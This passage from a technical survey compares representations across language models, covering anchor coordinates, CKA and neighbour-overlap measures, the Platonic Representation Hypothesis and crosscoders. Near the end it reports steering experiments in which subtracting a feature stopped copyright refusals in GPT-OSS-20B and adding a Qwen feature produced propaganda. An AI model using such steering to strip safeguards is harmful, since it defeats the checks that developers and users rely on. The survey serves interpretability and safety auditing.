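Kim and Han also trained classifiers on the anchor coordinates of prompts from four models and tested them on the fifth. One classifier predicted which of the ten behaviours a prompt belonged to. Its accuracy averaged 0.83 when the fifth model was Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi, but 0.16 when it was Gemma, compared with 0.10 for guessing. Separate classifiers distinguished the two sides of each contrast. Their average AUROC was 0.95 when tested on Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi and 0.74 when tested on Gemma, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

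The agreement among the four models is impressive given how much their training differs, but some of it may come from the sources of the prompts. The toxicity contrast sets toxic online comments against news articles, and the maths contrast sets school problems against exam questions on other subjects, so a direction could separate either pair by style alone. The ten-way classifier could also succeed by recognising data sets, since most behaviours had their own. Refusal is a better test because the harmful and harmless requests came from the same collection, and the four models still had an average cosine of 0.91 on it.

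Kim and Han also turned averaged coordinates back into directions in a model that had contributed no labelled examples. They did this by summing that model's anchors, each weighted by its coordinate. Adding these directions to Mistral's activations shifted several behaviours as intended, though usually less than Mistral's own directions did.

### Why Gemma might stand apart

The results for individual behaviours are more informative than the averages.

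| Behaviour | Cosine among the other four | Cosine of Gemma with the four | Share of Gemma's prompts identified in the ten-way test | AUROC on Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Toxicity | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Factual questions | 0.83 | −0.12 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| Refusal | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Science | 0.57 | −0.08 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The ten-way classifier recognised only 1% of Gemma's maths prompts, even though a classifier trained on the other models separated them almost perfectly from non-maths prompts. AUROC depends only on how a classifier ranks prompts, so adding a constant to all of Gemma's maths scores wouldn't change it, but could easily ruin the ten-way test, which picks the class with the highest score. The drop to 0.16 on the ten-way test is therefore poor evidence that Gemma lacks the other models' directions. We could check this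 by centring each model's coordinates on a large set of unlabelled prompts and rerunning the ten-way test.

For the factual contrast, Gemma's direction has a negative cosine with the other models' directions, which Kim and Han take to mean that it points the opposite way. But classifiers trained on the other models still ranked Gemma's factual prompts mostly correctly, with an AUROC of 0.83. If Gemma's direction were simply reversed, the AUROC would have been below 0.5.

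**Layer choice** explains part of the gap. For each model, Kim and Han picked the layer, from seven depths, that gave the highest agreement across families. Their appendix repeats the ten-way test with every model read at the same relative depth, but reports only the mean and standard deviation over the five families. At five eighths of the way up, the mean was 0.744 and the standard deviation 0.181. None of five numbers can be more than two standard deviations from their mean, so Gemma must have scored at least 0.38. Gemma's layer was 26 in both tests, so changing only the other models' layers more than doubled its score.

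But this doesn't close the gap. If the other four still averaged about 0.83, Gemma scored about 0.40. Gemma-2-2B, measured halfway through its layers, also differed from the other families, so the cause isn't specific to one model or layer. Comparing every Gemma layer with every layer of the other models, and reporting Gemma separately, would show how much of the gap remains when the best-matching layers are used.

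Scaling all activations by the same factor can't change the coordinates, because the method scales every anchor and direction to length one. A few very long activations could still distort the coordinates by shifting the average that the method subtracts. Suppose 299 anchors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and one more has length 300 in a new direction. The average is then close to a vector of length 1 in that new direction. After subtracting it, any two of the ordinary anchors have a cosine of about 0.5 instead of 0. Comparing the lengths of the 300 anchors in each model would reveal any such outliers, and dropping the longest few would show whether they matter. The chat template could have a related effect, because all the activations come from its last token, which differs between model families. Reading activations from the end of the prompt instead would help check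 for this.

Uneven geometry seems to fit the results best. Taking inner products with the anchors magnifies the directions in which the anchors vary most, so a small disagreement along one of those directions can make two nearly parallel vectors look unrelated or opposed. Suppose the direction for a behaviour is (0.2, 1) in one model and (−0.2, 1) in another, in matching coordinates. Their cosine is 0.92. If the second model's anchors vary ten times as much along the first axis as along the second, its direction becomes (−2, 1) in anchor coordinates and the cosine falls to 0.26. If they vary more than 25 times as much, the cosine is negative.

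Another result in the appendix supports this explanation. Classifiers trained on Gemma alone and tested on Mistral had an average AUROC of 0.92, barely below the 0.94 to 0.95 for training on Llama, Qwen or Phi alone. Classifiers trained on the other four families and tested on Gemma averaged 0.74. A dominant but irrelevant axis in Gemma would produce this asymmetry. A classifier trained on Gemma would learn to ignore the axis, so it would still work on a model where the axis hardly varies. Classifiers trained on the other models would not learn to ignore it, so it would dominate their scores on Gemma.

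Repeating the comparison with a whitened measure would test this, provided the covariance was estimated from many thousands of texts. The 300 anchors are far too few to estimate it in spaces of 3,584 to 5,120 dimensions. The texts need no labels and can differ between models. The recovery that Svendsen and colleagues found with Gemma-3-1B is encouraging, but they used a different generation of Gemma and, unlike Kim and Han, didn't subtract the mean when computing their cosine baseline.

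Gemma may really differ from the other models on some behaviours, particularly science, where its AUROC was close to chance. But the other four models agreed only moderately on science, so the direction may vary between models, with Gemma as an extreme case. A difference on all behaviours is harder to reconcile with the strong agreement that *Layers at Similar Depths* found between Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

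The most direct answer would come from fitting two linear maps, one from Llama to Gemma and one from Llama to Qwen, on the same large and varied set of texts, and using them to transfer Llama's ten directions. If the transferred directions work as well on held-out prompts in Gemma as in Qwen, the anchor coordinates were at fault. If the science direction fails only in Gemma, we would next train a probe on Gemma's own labelled science prompts. If that probe succeeds, Gemma represents the contrast linearly, but along a different direction from the one the map gives.

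## Measuring how far two representation spaces agree

To measure how similar two models are, researchers often compute a single score from their paired activations, without fitting a map between their representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) draws on such scores to propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name compares images and texts to the shadows that prisoners see in Plato's cave in place of real objects.

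### The case for convergence

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for a model that has to do many tasks, a larger model is more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

They also prove convergence in an idealised world, where every event produces one image and one text and neither loses any information. The models in the proof learn to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. The best such model gives two observations an inner product equal to their pointwise mutual information (the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than they would by chance) plus a constant. Two events occur together equally often whether we record them in images or in text, so an image model and a text model have the same inner products, apart from the constant. Subtracting each model's average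 activation removes the constant, and a rotation then relates the two spaces.

Real images and captions lose information. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to draw. They expect the information shared by two inputs to limit how far the models can agree.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. Those that did well on a wide range of tasks represented photographs of places more similarly to one another than those that did badly. They then took 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions, gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and treated each image and its caption as a shared input. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models. But the highest agreement score was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they left open whether the gap between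 that score and 1 was noise or a real difference.

### Two measures of agreement

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Ciernik and colleagues used to compare vision models across data sets, comes from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. The linear version works as follows:

1. Subtract each model's average activation from all its activations.
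2. For each model, make a table of the inner products between every two inputs, including each input with itself.
3. Read the two tables as two long lists of numbers and take the cosine between them.

If X and Y are the matrices of centred activations, this equals

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotations and uniform changes of scale don't affect the score, but stretching does. Suppose model A's activations vary equally and independently along two axes, and model B is the same except that it stretches the first axis by a factor of 3. An exact linear map relates the two models, but their CKA is 10/√(2 × 82), or 0.78.

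The other measure, mutual nearest neighbours, uses only the order of the distances. An input's k nearest neighbours in a model are the k other inputs whose activations are closest to its own. The score is the share of these neighbours that the two models have in common, averaged over all inputs. If the three nearest neighbours of a cat photograph are dog, lion and horse in one model and dog, lion and truck in the other, that photograph scores 2/3.

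Two models can have a perfect nearest-neighbour score even when no linear map relates their representations. For example, three inputs might have activations 0, 1 and 3 in model A and 0, 1 and 10 in model B. Each input has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but no affine map turns the first set of activations into the second.

Huh and colleagues used this measure of neighbour overlap with k = 10. They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They argue that CKA is too strict because it also counts how similar a model finds unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. The reason is fair, but they chose the measure after seeing the results. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) objects that the link between performance and similarity appears only when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap.

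### What unrelated spaces score

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that both measures give positive scores to models with nothing in common, and that these scores can be large for CKA.

To see why, suppose that each of n inputs has d independent random numbers as its activation in model A and d unrelated random numbers in model B, all with mean 0 and variance 1. In either table, an input's inner product with itself is about d, because it is a sum of d squares. The inner product of two different inputs averages 0, with a typical size of √d. The n diagonal entries are therefore large in both tables, and together they contribute about nd² to the inner product of the two tables. The other entries cancel out on average. The squared length of each table is about nd² + n²d, so the cosine is

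nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d).

With 1,024 dimensions and 1,024 inputs, the two models score 0.5, half of the maximum, only because every input resembles itself in both.

Neighbour overlap does not have this problem, because its expected value by chance does not depend on width. A random set of 10 of the other 1,023 inputs contains any given neighbour with probability 10/1,023, so the expected overlap is about 0.01.

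| Dimensions in both models | CKA by chance, 1,024 inputs | 10-neighbour overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so they behave as if they had fewer dimensions, and their chance scores are lower than these. Using more inputs also lowers the scores. With 100,000 inputs and 1,024 dimensions, the formula gives 0.01. Corrected versions of CKA remove the diagonal's contribution. The bias can go the other way if researchers record only some of a network's units, as they must in a brain. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) found that the usual estimators then understate the similarity, and derived a correction.

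The number of layers can also inflate scores. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. Two 32-layer models give 1,024 layer pairs, and the highest of 1,000 independent random scores is, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations above their mean. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers are similar, but it still grows with depth. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so their scores could rise with size even if the models were no more alike.

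### Shuffling the pairs

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by measuring what the same procedure gives when the inputs don't match:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each image is paired with a random caption. Use the same shuffle in every layer, and again keep the highest score.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times, for example 200.
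4. Put the real score and the 200 shuffled ones in order, and take the 191st of the 201 values as the threshold. About 5% of the values lie above it.
5. Subtract the threshold from the real score and divide by 1 minus the threshold. If the result is negative, set it to 0.

With a real score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.52, the calibrated score is 0.08/0.48, or about 0.17. A perfect score stays at 1. Each shuffle must repeat the selection of the best layer pair. When Gröger and colleagues calibrated each layer pair separately and then took the maximum, the scores of unrelated models still rose with depth.

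The method assumes that any input could be swapped with any other, which isn't true of tokens from the same text. A researcher comparing language models token by token should swap whole texts rather than single tokens, or the threshold will be too low.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions. They measured how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

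| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Similarity after the best rotation (Procrustes) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Calibration preserved the trend in neighbour overlap but removed much of the trend in the other two measures. A version of CKA that weights only close pairs showed no agreement after calibration, so the models seemed to agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours are. Comparisons of video models with language models gave a similar result. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models that agreed on everything would also agree on neighbourhoods.

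The calibration is clearly right about unrelated models, but the loss of the trend in CKA is less certain. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the chance level of a maximum over layers depends on the layers' effective dimension. The layer pair with the highest real score need not have the highest chance score. Suppose one pair scores 0.40, against 0.05 by chance, and another scores 0.38, against 0.35 by chance. The real maximum is 0.40 and the shuffled maximum is about 0.35, so the calibrated score is only 0.08. The first pair alone would score 0.37. If larger models contain more layers like those in the second pair, their calibrated scores can fall even while their best layers become more alike.

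Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the trend in the LLaMA-1 family from 0.68 to −0.85, a drop they could predict from each model's features alone. When they fixed the layer in advance, using either the middle or the last layer, the trend of calibrated CKA with language-model size kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question, which seems right.

### Which inputs are close, and how close

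Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two differences with a two-by-two design.

| | Which inputs are related | Also how far apart they are |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Shared nearest neighbours | Shared neighbours, weighted by agreement on distance |
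| Global | Shared links of the spanning tree | Shared links, weighted by agreement on distance |

A minimum spanning tree joins all the inputs with the smallest total length of links. It can be built by going through the pairs from closest to furthest apart and linking each pair unless earlier links already connect them. With n inputs, each tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that the two models' trees have in common.

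The weighted versions multiply each shared neighbour or link by

exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ),

where D_A and D_B are the two models' distances for that pair of inputs, after dividing all of a model's distances by their 90th percentile. The number τ sets the tolerance. If a pair is 10% further apart in one model than in the other, its weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and 0.00007 at τ = 0.01.

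When distances were ignored, all 204 pairs of models agreed significantly on both neighbours and tree links after calibration, and agreement generally rose with model size. Requiring the distances to match reduced both scores at almost the same rate.

| Tolerance τ | Share of the neighbour score that remains | Share of the tree score that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
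| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The trend with model size also weakened as the tolerance shrank. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

The local half of this conclusion is stronger than the global half. Every spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, because we reach that link before any other link to the input and add it while the input is still unconnected. Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of the links that a vision model and a language model share. The tree score therefore mostly repeats a local score with k = 1, which would explain why You and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.968 between their local and global scores. The two models also shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues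 could not establish a trend with size among these links.

An average weight of about 0.86 at τ = 1 suggests that the models' distances for shared neighbours typically differ by roughly 15% to 20%. Whether that is a small difference depends on how closely unrelated distances would match. If nearly all neighbours lie at similar distances in both models, they would match this well too. The calibration doesn't test for this, because shuffled models share hardly any neighbours, so two models can exceed the threshold by sharing neighbours, even if their distances don't agree. A better test would keep the shared neighbours and shuffle only their distances.

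A disagreement about distances rules out an exact rotation with a uniform change of scale, but not a linear map.

### Convergence in larger data sets

All of these results use 1,024 inputs and depend heavily on that number. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) looked for the neighbours of the same 1,024 images and captions in much larger collections. With k = 10, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 among the original inputs to 0.008 among 15 million. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

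In a small collection, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be another vehicle because nothing closer is available, and the same goes for its caption. Among millions of inputs, the two models find good but different matches. The vision model's closest match is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same model of car in any pose.

The overlap stayed stable as the collection grew if k was kept at 1% of its size. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement that survived calibration is coarse. In a collection of 15 million, 1% is 150,000 inputs, which is too many to call local. Among a million inputs, the trend with language-model strength likewise disappeared at k = 10 and returned when k was 1% of the collection.

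Shi and colleagues reply that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale, since ten neighbours cover a shorter distance in a denser collection. Koepke and colleagues accept that a fixed k gives a finer test in a larger collection, but they still found overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 between models of the same kind, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA or two vision models. Since models can agree even under the finer test, the low scores between images and text reflect a real difference in how the models arrange details.

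Koepke and colleagues tried to locate this difference with 50,000 labelled photographs and long captions, using CKA and representational similarity analysis, which correlates the order of all the distances. Agreement between vision and language models reached 83% to 92% of the level between two vision models on CKA, but only 51% to 58% on the order of distances. The correlation between the orders was 0.75 when they kept only the three directions in which the activations vary most, and 0.55 when they kept all directions. They conclude that models share a coarse layout and differ in the detail. However, agreement among photographs of a single class was 77% to 85% of the level for two vision models, higher than for the whole collection, which fits this conclusion less well.

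They also tested whether 55 language models, including recent ones, followed the original trend. On exam questions, maths and logic, recent models agreed with vision models no more than older ones. On two older benchmarks closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) partly defends the hypothesis, attributing the missing trend to short, noisy captions. For 21 language models, agreement with a vision model correlated with scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, at only 0.26 and 0.46 on two collections with such captions. On a collection with long, careful captions written by people, the correlation was 0.66, before and after calibration. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut those captions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. Agreement correlated with scores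 on school science questions at 0.73 but not significantly with scores on maths problems, which makes sense if images and text mainly share factual knowledge.

This is good evidence that the trend didn't end with older models. But the experiments use ten neighbours out of 1,024, so the objection that the agreement is coarse still stands. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* also found that about 100 dimensions capture most of the agreement, while the language models have 1,536 to 5,120.

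Most of this dispute concerns images and text, the hardest case. Two models given the same text agree much more. The same paper reports an overlap of about 0.5 between a Qwen model and a text-embedding model across many early and middle layers, compared with a maximum of 0.143 between Qwen and a vision model on the same data.

### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Some of the agreement between two language models' representations may not come from training. Two captions that share most of their words are likely to have similar activations in almost any model, including an untrained one.

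In the extreme case, two "networks" each apply a different random rotation to the pixels of an image and do nothing else. Neither has learned anything, but rotation preserves the inner products between images, so their CKA and neighbour overlap are both exactly 1. Shuffling doesn't correct this, because it breaks the link between the two copies of each image, so the shuffled scores are low and the calibrated score stays at 1. The method tests only whether the activations are related at all, and these are related through the pixels.

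Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, found nearly this in practice. They made two image classifiers effectively random by adding large noise to every weight. The first layers of these networks had a CKA of 0.99 on 20 small photographs, while a trained network and a version of it trained further on similar images scored only 0.95. Training may not change the first layer much. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) reports that a trained network's first layer can have a CKA of nearly 1 with the same layer before training.

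Cui and colleagues correct for this by removing the part of each model's table that the inputs explain. If K is the table of inner products between activations and K₀ is the table of inner products between the raw inputs, they compute

K − αK₀,

with α chosen to make the result as small as possible in total squared size. They do this for both models, adjust the results so that they are valid tables of inner products, and compute CKA as before. The random pair's score fell from 0.99 to 0.43 and the trained pair's from 0.95 to 0.72, which puts them in the right order.

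In a larger test, they compared one classifier with 50 others trained on different images, and counted how many of these pairs scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. With ordinary CKA, either none or 28% of them did in the fourth of eight blocks of layers, depending on how the researchers had made the random networks. With the corrected version, all of them did. In the last two blocks, none did with either version, perhaps because the networks had learned different classes.

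The correction also helped with text. Cui and colleagues trained copies of a multilingual model on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian sentences. They expected the copies trained on languages less like English to move further from the original model. The rank correlation with the similarity of the languages was −0.36 for ordinary CKA and 0.92 for the corrected version. Because the test covered only four languages, the size of the change is more convincing than the exact figures.

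The method assumes that the inputs' similarity simply adds to the model's own, which is more plausible in early layers than in late ones. Cui and colleagues tried removing the similarity in the previous layer instead. This helped in deeper layers, but it also discards everything the earlier layers have learned. For text, a researcher also has to decide what counts as similarity between raw inputs, such as shared words or similar token vectors.

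*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) describes a problem that the correction can't remove in general. Suppose the inputs are striped patterns at every angle. One network distinguishes angles most finely near the vertical, and another near the horizontal. Turning every pattern by 90 degrees would make the two networks identical, but their tables differ. The turn leaves the table of raw inputs unchanged, so the correction subtracts the same amount from both networks' tables and the difference remains.

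A simpler safeguard is to run the same inputs through untrained copies of both models and report how much more the trained models agree than the untrained ones. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* includes randomly initialised models among its baselines for this reason.

Input-driven similarity is a serious problem for anyone who wants to show that two models *learned* the same thing, but less of a problem for someone who wants to carry a probe from one model to the other. In the rotated-pixels example, an exact rotation relates the two spaces, so every probe transfers perfectly.

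### From a significant score to a usable concept

A significant calibrated score lets us reject the hypothesis that the two sets of activations are unrelated, which is a weak requirement for two models that process the same inputs. With 1,024 inputs, ten neighbours and one pair of layers, the overlap expected by chance is 0.0098. If we treat the inputs as independent, any overlap above about 0.0115 is significant at the 5% level, so two models could pass the test even if nearly 99% of their neighbours differ.

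A high score can also hide an important disagreement. Suppose two models each have two independent directions, and the activations spread ten times as widely along the first as along the second. The models agree perfectly on the first direction and are unrelated on the second. Their CKA is 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999. If the second direction represents whether a request is harmful, a probe trained on it in one model would be useless in the other. Neighbour overlap would reveal the problem in two dimensions, but in a space with thousands of directions, one direction with so little spread hardly affects which inputs are closest.

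CKA can stay high even when a model's behaviour changes greatly. In *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026), training LLaVA, which accepts both images and text, on text alone to stop it producing harmful answers cut the success rate of attacks through images from 86% to 1%. The CKA between the visual representations before and after training was still 0.95. In the other five combinations of model and experiment, a lower CKA did go with a larger effect on behaviour, so the score still has some use as a guide.

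Low scores are also inconclusive, because stretching a representation space is enough to lower CKA. Whatever the score, testing the concept requires carrying a probe across a fitted map and measuring its accuracy on held-out inputs.

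## Features both models have and features only one has

A similarity score doesn't identify which directions two models share. To find the shared directions, researchers either split the aligned spaces into shared and private subspaces or learn one dictionary of features for both models and look for features that only one model uses.

### Shared and private subspaces

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, compared 25 vision transformers and 19 language models. They reduce each model's activations to the same number of dimensions, whiten them and rotate the models into a common space. If Z_a and Z_b are the resulting matrices for models a and b, with one row for each of n shared inputs, they average

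(Z_aᵀZ_b + Z_bᵀZ_a) / (2(n − 1))

over all pairs of different models and call the result S. The eigenvectors of S with the r largest eigenvalues span the shared subspace, and those with the r smallest span the private one.

After whitening, uᵀSu for a unit vector u is the correlation between two models' activations along u, averaged over all pairs of models. In the earlier example, two models agree perfectly on one direction and are unrelated on another with much less variance. Their CKA was 0.9999, but S has an eigenvalue of 1 for the first direction and 0 for the second, so the split reveals the disagreement.

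Shang and colleagues interpret the shared subspace as semantic content and the private one as each model's special capabilities, such as an image model's sensitivity to fine visual detail. The split alone can't establish this, because it yields a private subspace for any models, and the researcher chooses its size. Whitening also scales up directions that hardly vary, and some of those may be noise, which is uncorrelated between models just as private features are.

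Their main result concerns displacements, the vectors from one input's activation to another's. They averaged the activations for each of many concepts, such as dog and cat. After rotation, they measured the cosine between the two models' vectors for the same concept, and the cosine between the two models' displacements for the same pair of concepts.

| Models compared | Same concept | Displacement between two concepts |
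|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Two vision models | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| A vision and a language model | 0.25 | 0.49 |

For single images and captions, the displacement cosines were 0.18 to 0.28 lower. Randomly initialised networks scored near zero, so the agreement comes from training. The table probably exaggerates the contrast between its two columns, because Shang and colleagues restore each model's average activation before comparing concepts, and this constant cancels out of a displacement. An affine map would also remove it.

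A subspace split can also separate at most as many directions as the space has dimensions. But a model may have many thousands of features, so most features will lie partly in both subspaces.

### How a crosscoder describes two models

Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, work with individual features. For each input x, a crosscoder takes the paired activations hᴬ(x) and hᴮ(x) and computes one strength f_j(x), zero or positive, for each feature j. It then rebuilds both activations from the same strengths:

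ĥᴬ(x) = Σ f_j(x) d_jᴬ + bᴬ

ĥᴮ(x) = Σ f_j(x) d_jᴮ + bᴮ

Each feature has two decoder vectors, d_jᴬ and d_jᴮ, which can have different numbers of entries. Training reduces the squared error of both reconstructions while keeping most strengths at zero. Jiralerspong and Bricken use BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch, an average of 200 per pair of activations.

If a feature is useful for only one model, its decoder vector for the other should shrink towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

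R_j = ‖d_jᴬ‖ / (‖d_jᴬ‖ + ‖d_jᴮ‖).

A value near 1 suggests that only model A has the feature, a value near 0 that only model B has it, and a value near 0.5 that both have it.

A feature can have a relative norm of 0.5 and still point in different directions in the two models. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measures the angle between the two decoder vectors. The paper compares three models with versions fine-tuned on human preferences by six methods. After one of these methods, direct preference optimisation, linear probes separated preferred from rejected answers less well in two of the three model families, and Sinha and colleagues associate this with shared features that had rotated. The angle is informative here because fine-tuning starts from the original model's coordinates. It would mean nothing between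 Llama and Qwen, which don't share coordinates.

### Shared features that look exclusive

The relative norm is only as reliable as the training that produced it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the original crosscoder objective can make a shared feature look exclusive. That objective adds an L1 penalty, which for each feature is proportional to

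f_j(x) (‖d_jᴬ‖ + ‖d_jᴮ‖).

Suppose a feature adds a vector of length 1 to a chat model's activations and a vector of length 0.2 to those of the base model it was made from. The feature always has strength 1, and the penalty on decoder length has weight 0.4. If the true length is c, training minimises (c − w)² + 0.4w over the decoder length w, which gives w = c − 0.2, or zero if c is below 0.2. The chat decoder therefore has length 0.8 and the base decoder has length 0. The feature looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model also has it, with a vector a fifth as long. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

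Minder and colleagues call the other failure latent decoupling. A crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one feature for both models, or with a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active on the same inputs. The L1 penalty is the same either way, because it adds up the lengths of the two models' decoder vectors. They found pairs of chat-only and base-only features with a cosine similarity of 1.

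They detect both problems with a test called latent scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only feature and finds the multiple β of its chat vector that best fits each model's activations, by minimising

Σ ‖β f_j(x) d_jᶜʰᵃᵗ − h(x)‖²

over many inputs. The ratio of the base model's β to the chat model's is near 0 for a feature that only the chat model has and near 1 for one that both have equally. In the shrinkage example, the two values are 0.25 and 1.25, and their ratio of 0.2 recovers the feature's true relative strength. Minder and colleagues also fit β separately to the crosscoder's reconstructions and to its errors. A feature lost to shrinkage appears in the base model's errors, and a decoupled one appears in its reconstructions.

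BatchTopK should reduce both problems because it limits the number of active features and doesn't penalise the length of their vectors. Without that penalty, there is no reason to shrink a small contribution to zero, and the limit discourages using two features to represent one concept. Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Most of the 3,176 features labelled chat-only in the L1 crosscoder failed the scaling test, whereas most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features passed.

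A causal test gave the same result. Minder and colleagues added the chat vectors of selected features to the base model's activations, ran the sums through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they used the 3,176 features ranked most chat-specific by the norm. Early in a response, adding the top half of these features reduced the divergence by 50%, while adding the bottom half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half reduced the divergence no more than the bottom half.

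Even the BatchTopK crosscoder misses much of the difference in behaviour between the two models. Using every feature reduced the divergence by 78% early in a response but by only 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder reconstructed explained no more of the difference than the part it missed.

### Exclusive features that joint training misses

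Training one dictionary on both models at once leads to the opposite mistake, because a shared feature reduces reconstruction error for both models and an exclusive feature reduces it for only one. Suppose there are 1,000 shared concepts and 100 exclusive ones, all equally common and equally large, and the dictionary has room for 1,000 features. The best dictionary then contains every shared concept and no exclusive ones.

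A standard crosscoder finds features that lean towards one model but aren't exclusive to it. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained one on their Llama and Qwen models. The 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, and the 500 that leaned most towards Qwen had an average of 0.17.

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides its dictionary in advance into features for model A only, features for model B only, and shared features. It reconstructs A's activations from the A-only and shared features, and B's from the B-only and shared features. An A-only feature has no decoder vector in B, so errors in reconstructing B never affect it. The main runs reserved 5% of the 131,072 features (about 6,550) for each model.

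Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial data, where they knew the right answer:

1. They drew 2,048 concepts as random directions in 256 dimensions, and assigned 2.5% of them to model A only and 2.5% to model B only.
2. For each data point, they activated a few concepts and added up their vectors to get A's activation.
3. They did the same for B, after passing its concept vectors through a random affine map.
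4. They trained each kind of crosscoder on 800 million pairs and counted a concept as recovered if some feature had a cosine above 0.8 with it.

The dedicated crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard one, especially when the dictionary had fewer than 2,048 features. It also usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts in the wrong part of the dictionary, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this tradeoff worthwhile for safety audits, where overlooking a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

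That is a sensible choice for a screening tool, but the number of false positives in real models could be large. The artificial concepts are exact directions, and the researchers know how many are exclusive. Nobody knows how many concepts are exclusive to Llama or Qwen, so the size of each exclusive part is a guess. If a part is too big, training can still reduce the error by filling the spare places with shared concepts, once for each model, which is latent decoupling again, this time encouraged by the architecture.

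The Llama and Qwen results fit this explanation. Each model's exclusive part contained features for hacking, violence, explicit sexual content, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safety training. Both models refused such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that these features may be false positives, and suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms.

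### What the Llama and Qwen comparison found

About 9,300 of the exclusive features in the two models were active and interpretable. Jiralerspong and Bricken had a language model flag those related to a list of concerns, such as bias, censorship, deception and violence. This left 251 features for Qwen and 351 for Llama, and they chose some of these to test by steering.

The clearest example of a feature found in only one model was a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the feature's vector produced propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. A Llama feature for American exceptionalism turned a balanced answer about the United States into an assertion of its superiority. Earlier work had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect ideological differences. The best evidence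 that the method can also find unexpected differences is a feature that controls copyright refusals in GPT-OSS-20B, which they found by comparing it with a DeepSeek model. Subtracting that feature stopped the refusals, although the model then mostly invented the text it was asked to reproduce.

Some features reappeared much more often than others. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five dedicated crosscoders on Llama and Qwen, three with 5% partitions and different random seeds, and two with smaller partitions. All five had the Communist Party feature and four had the American exceptionalism feature, but only two had a separate feature for Taiwan and only two had one for Hong Kong.

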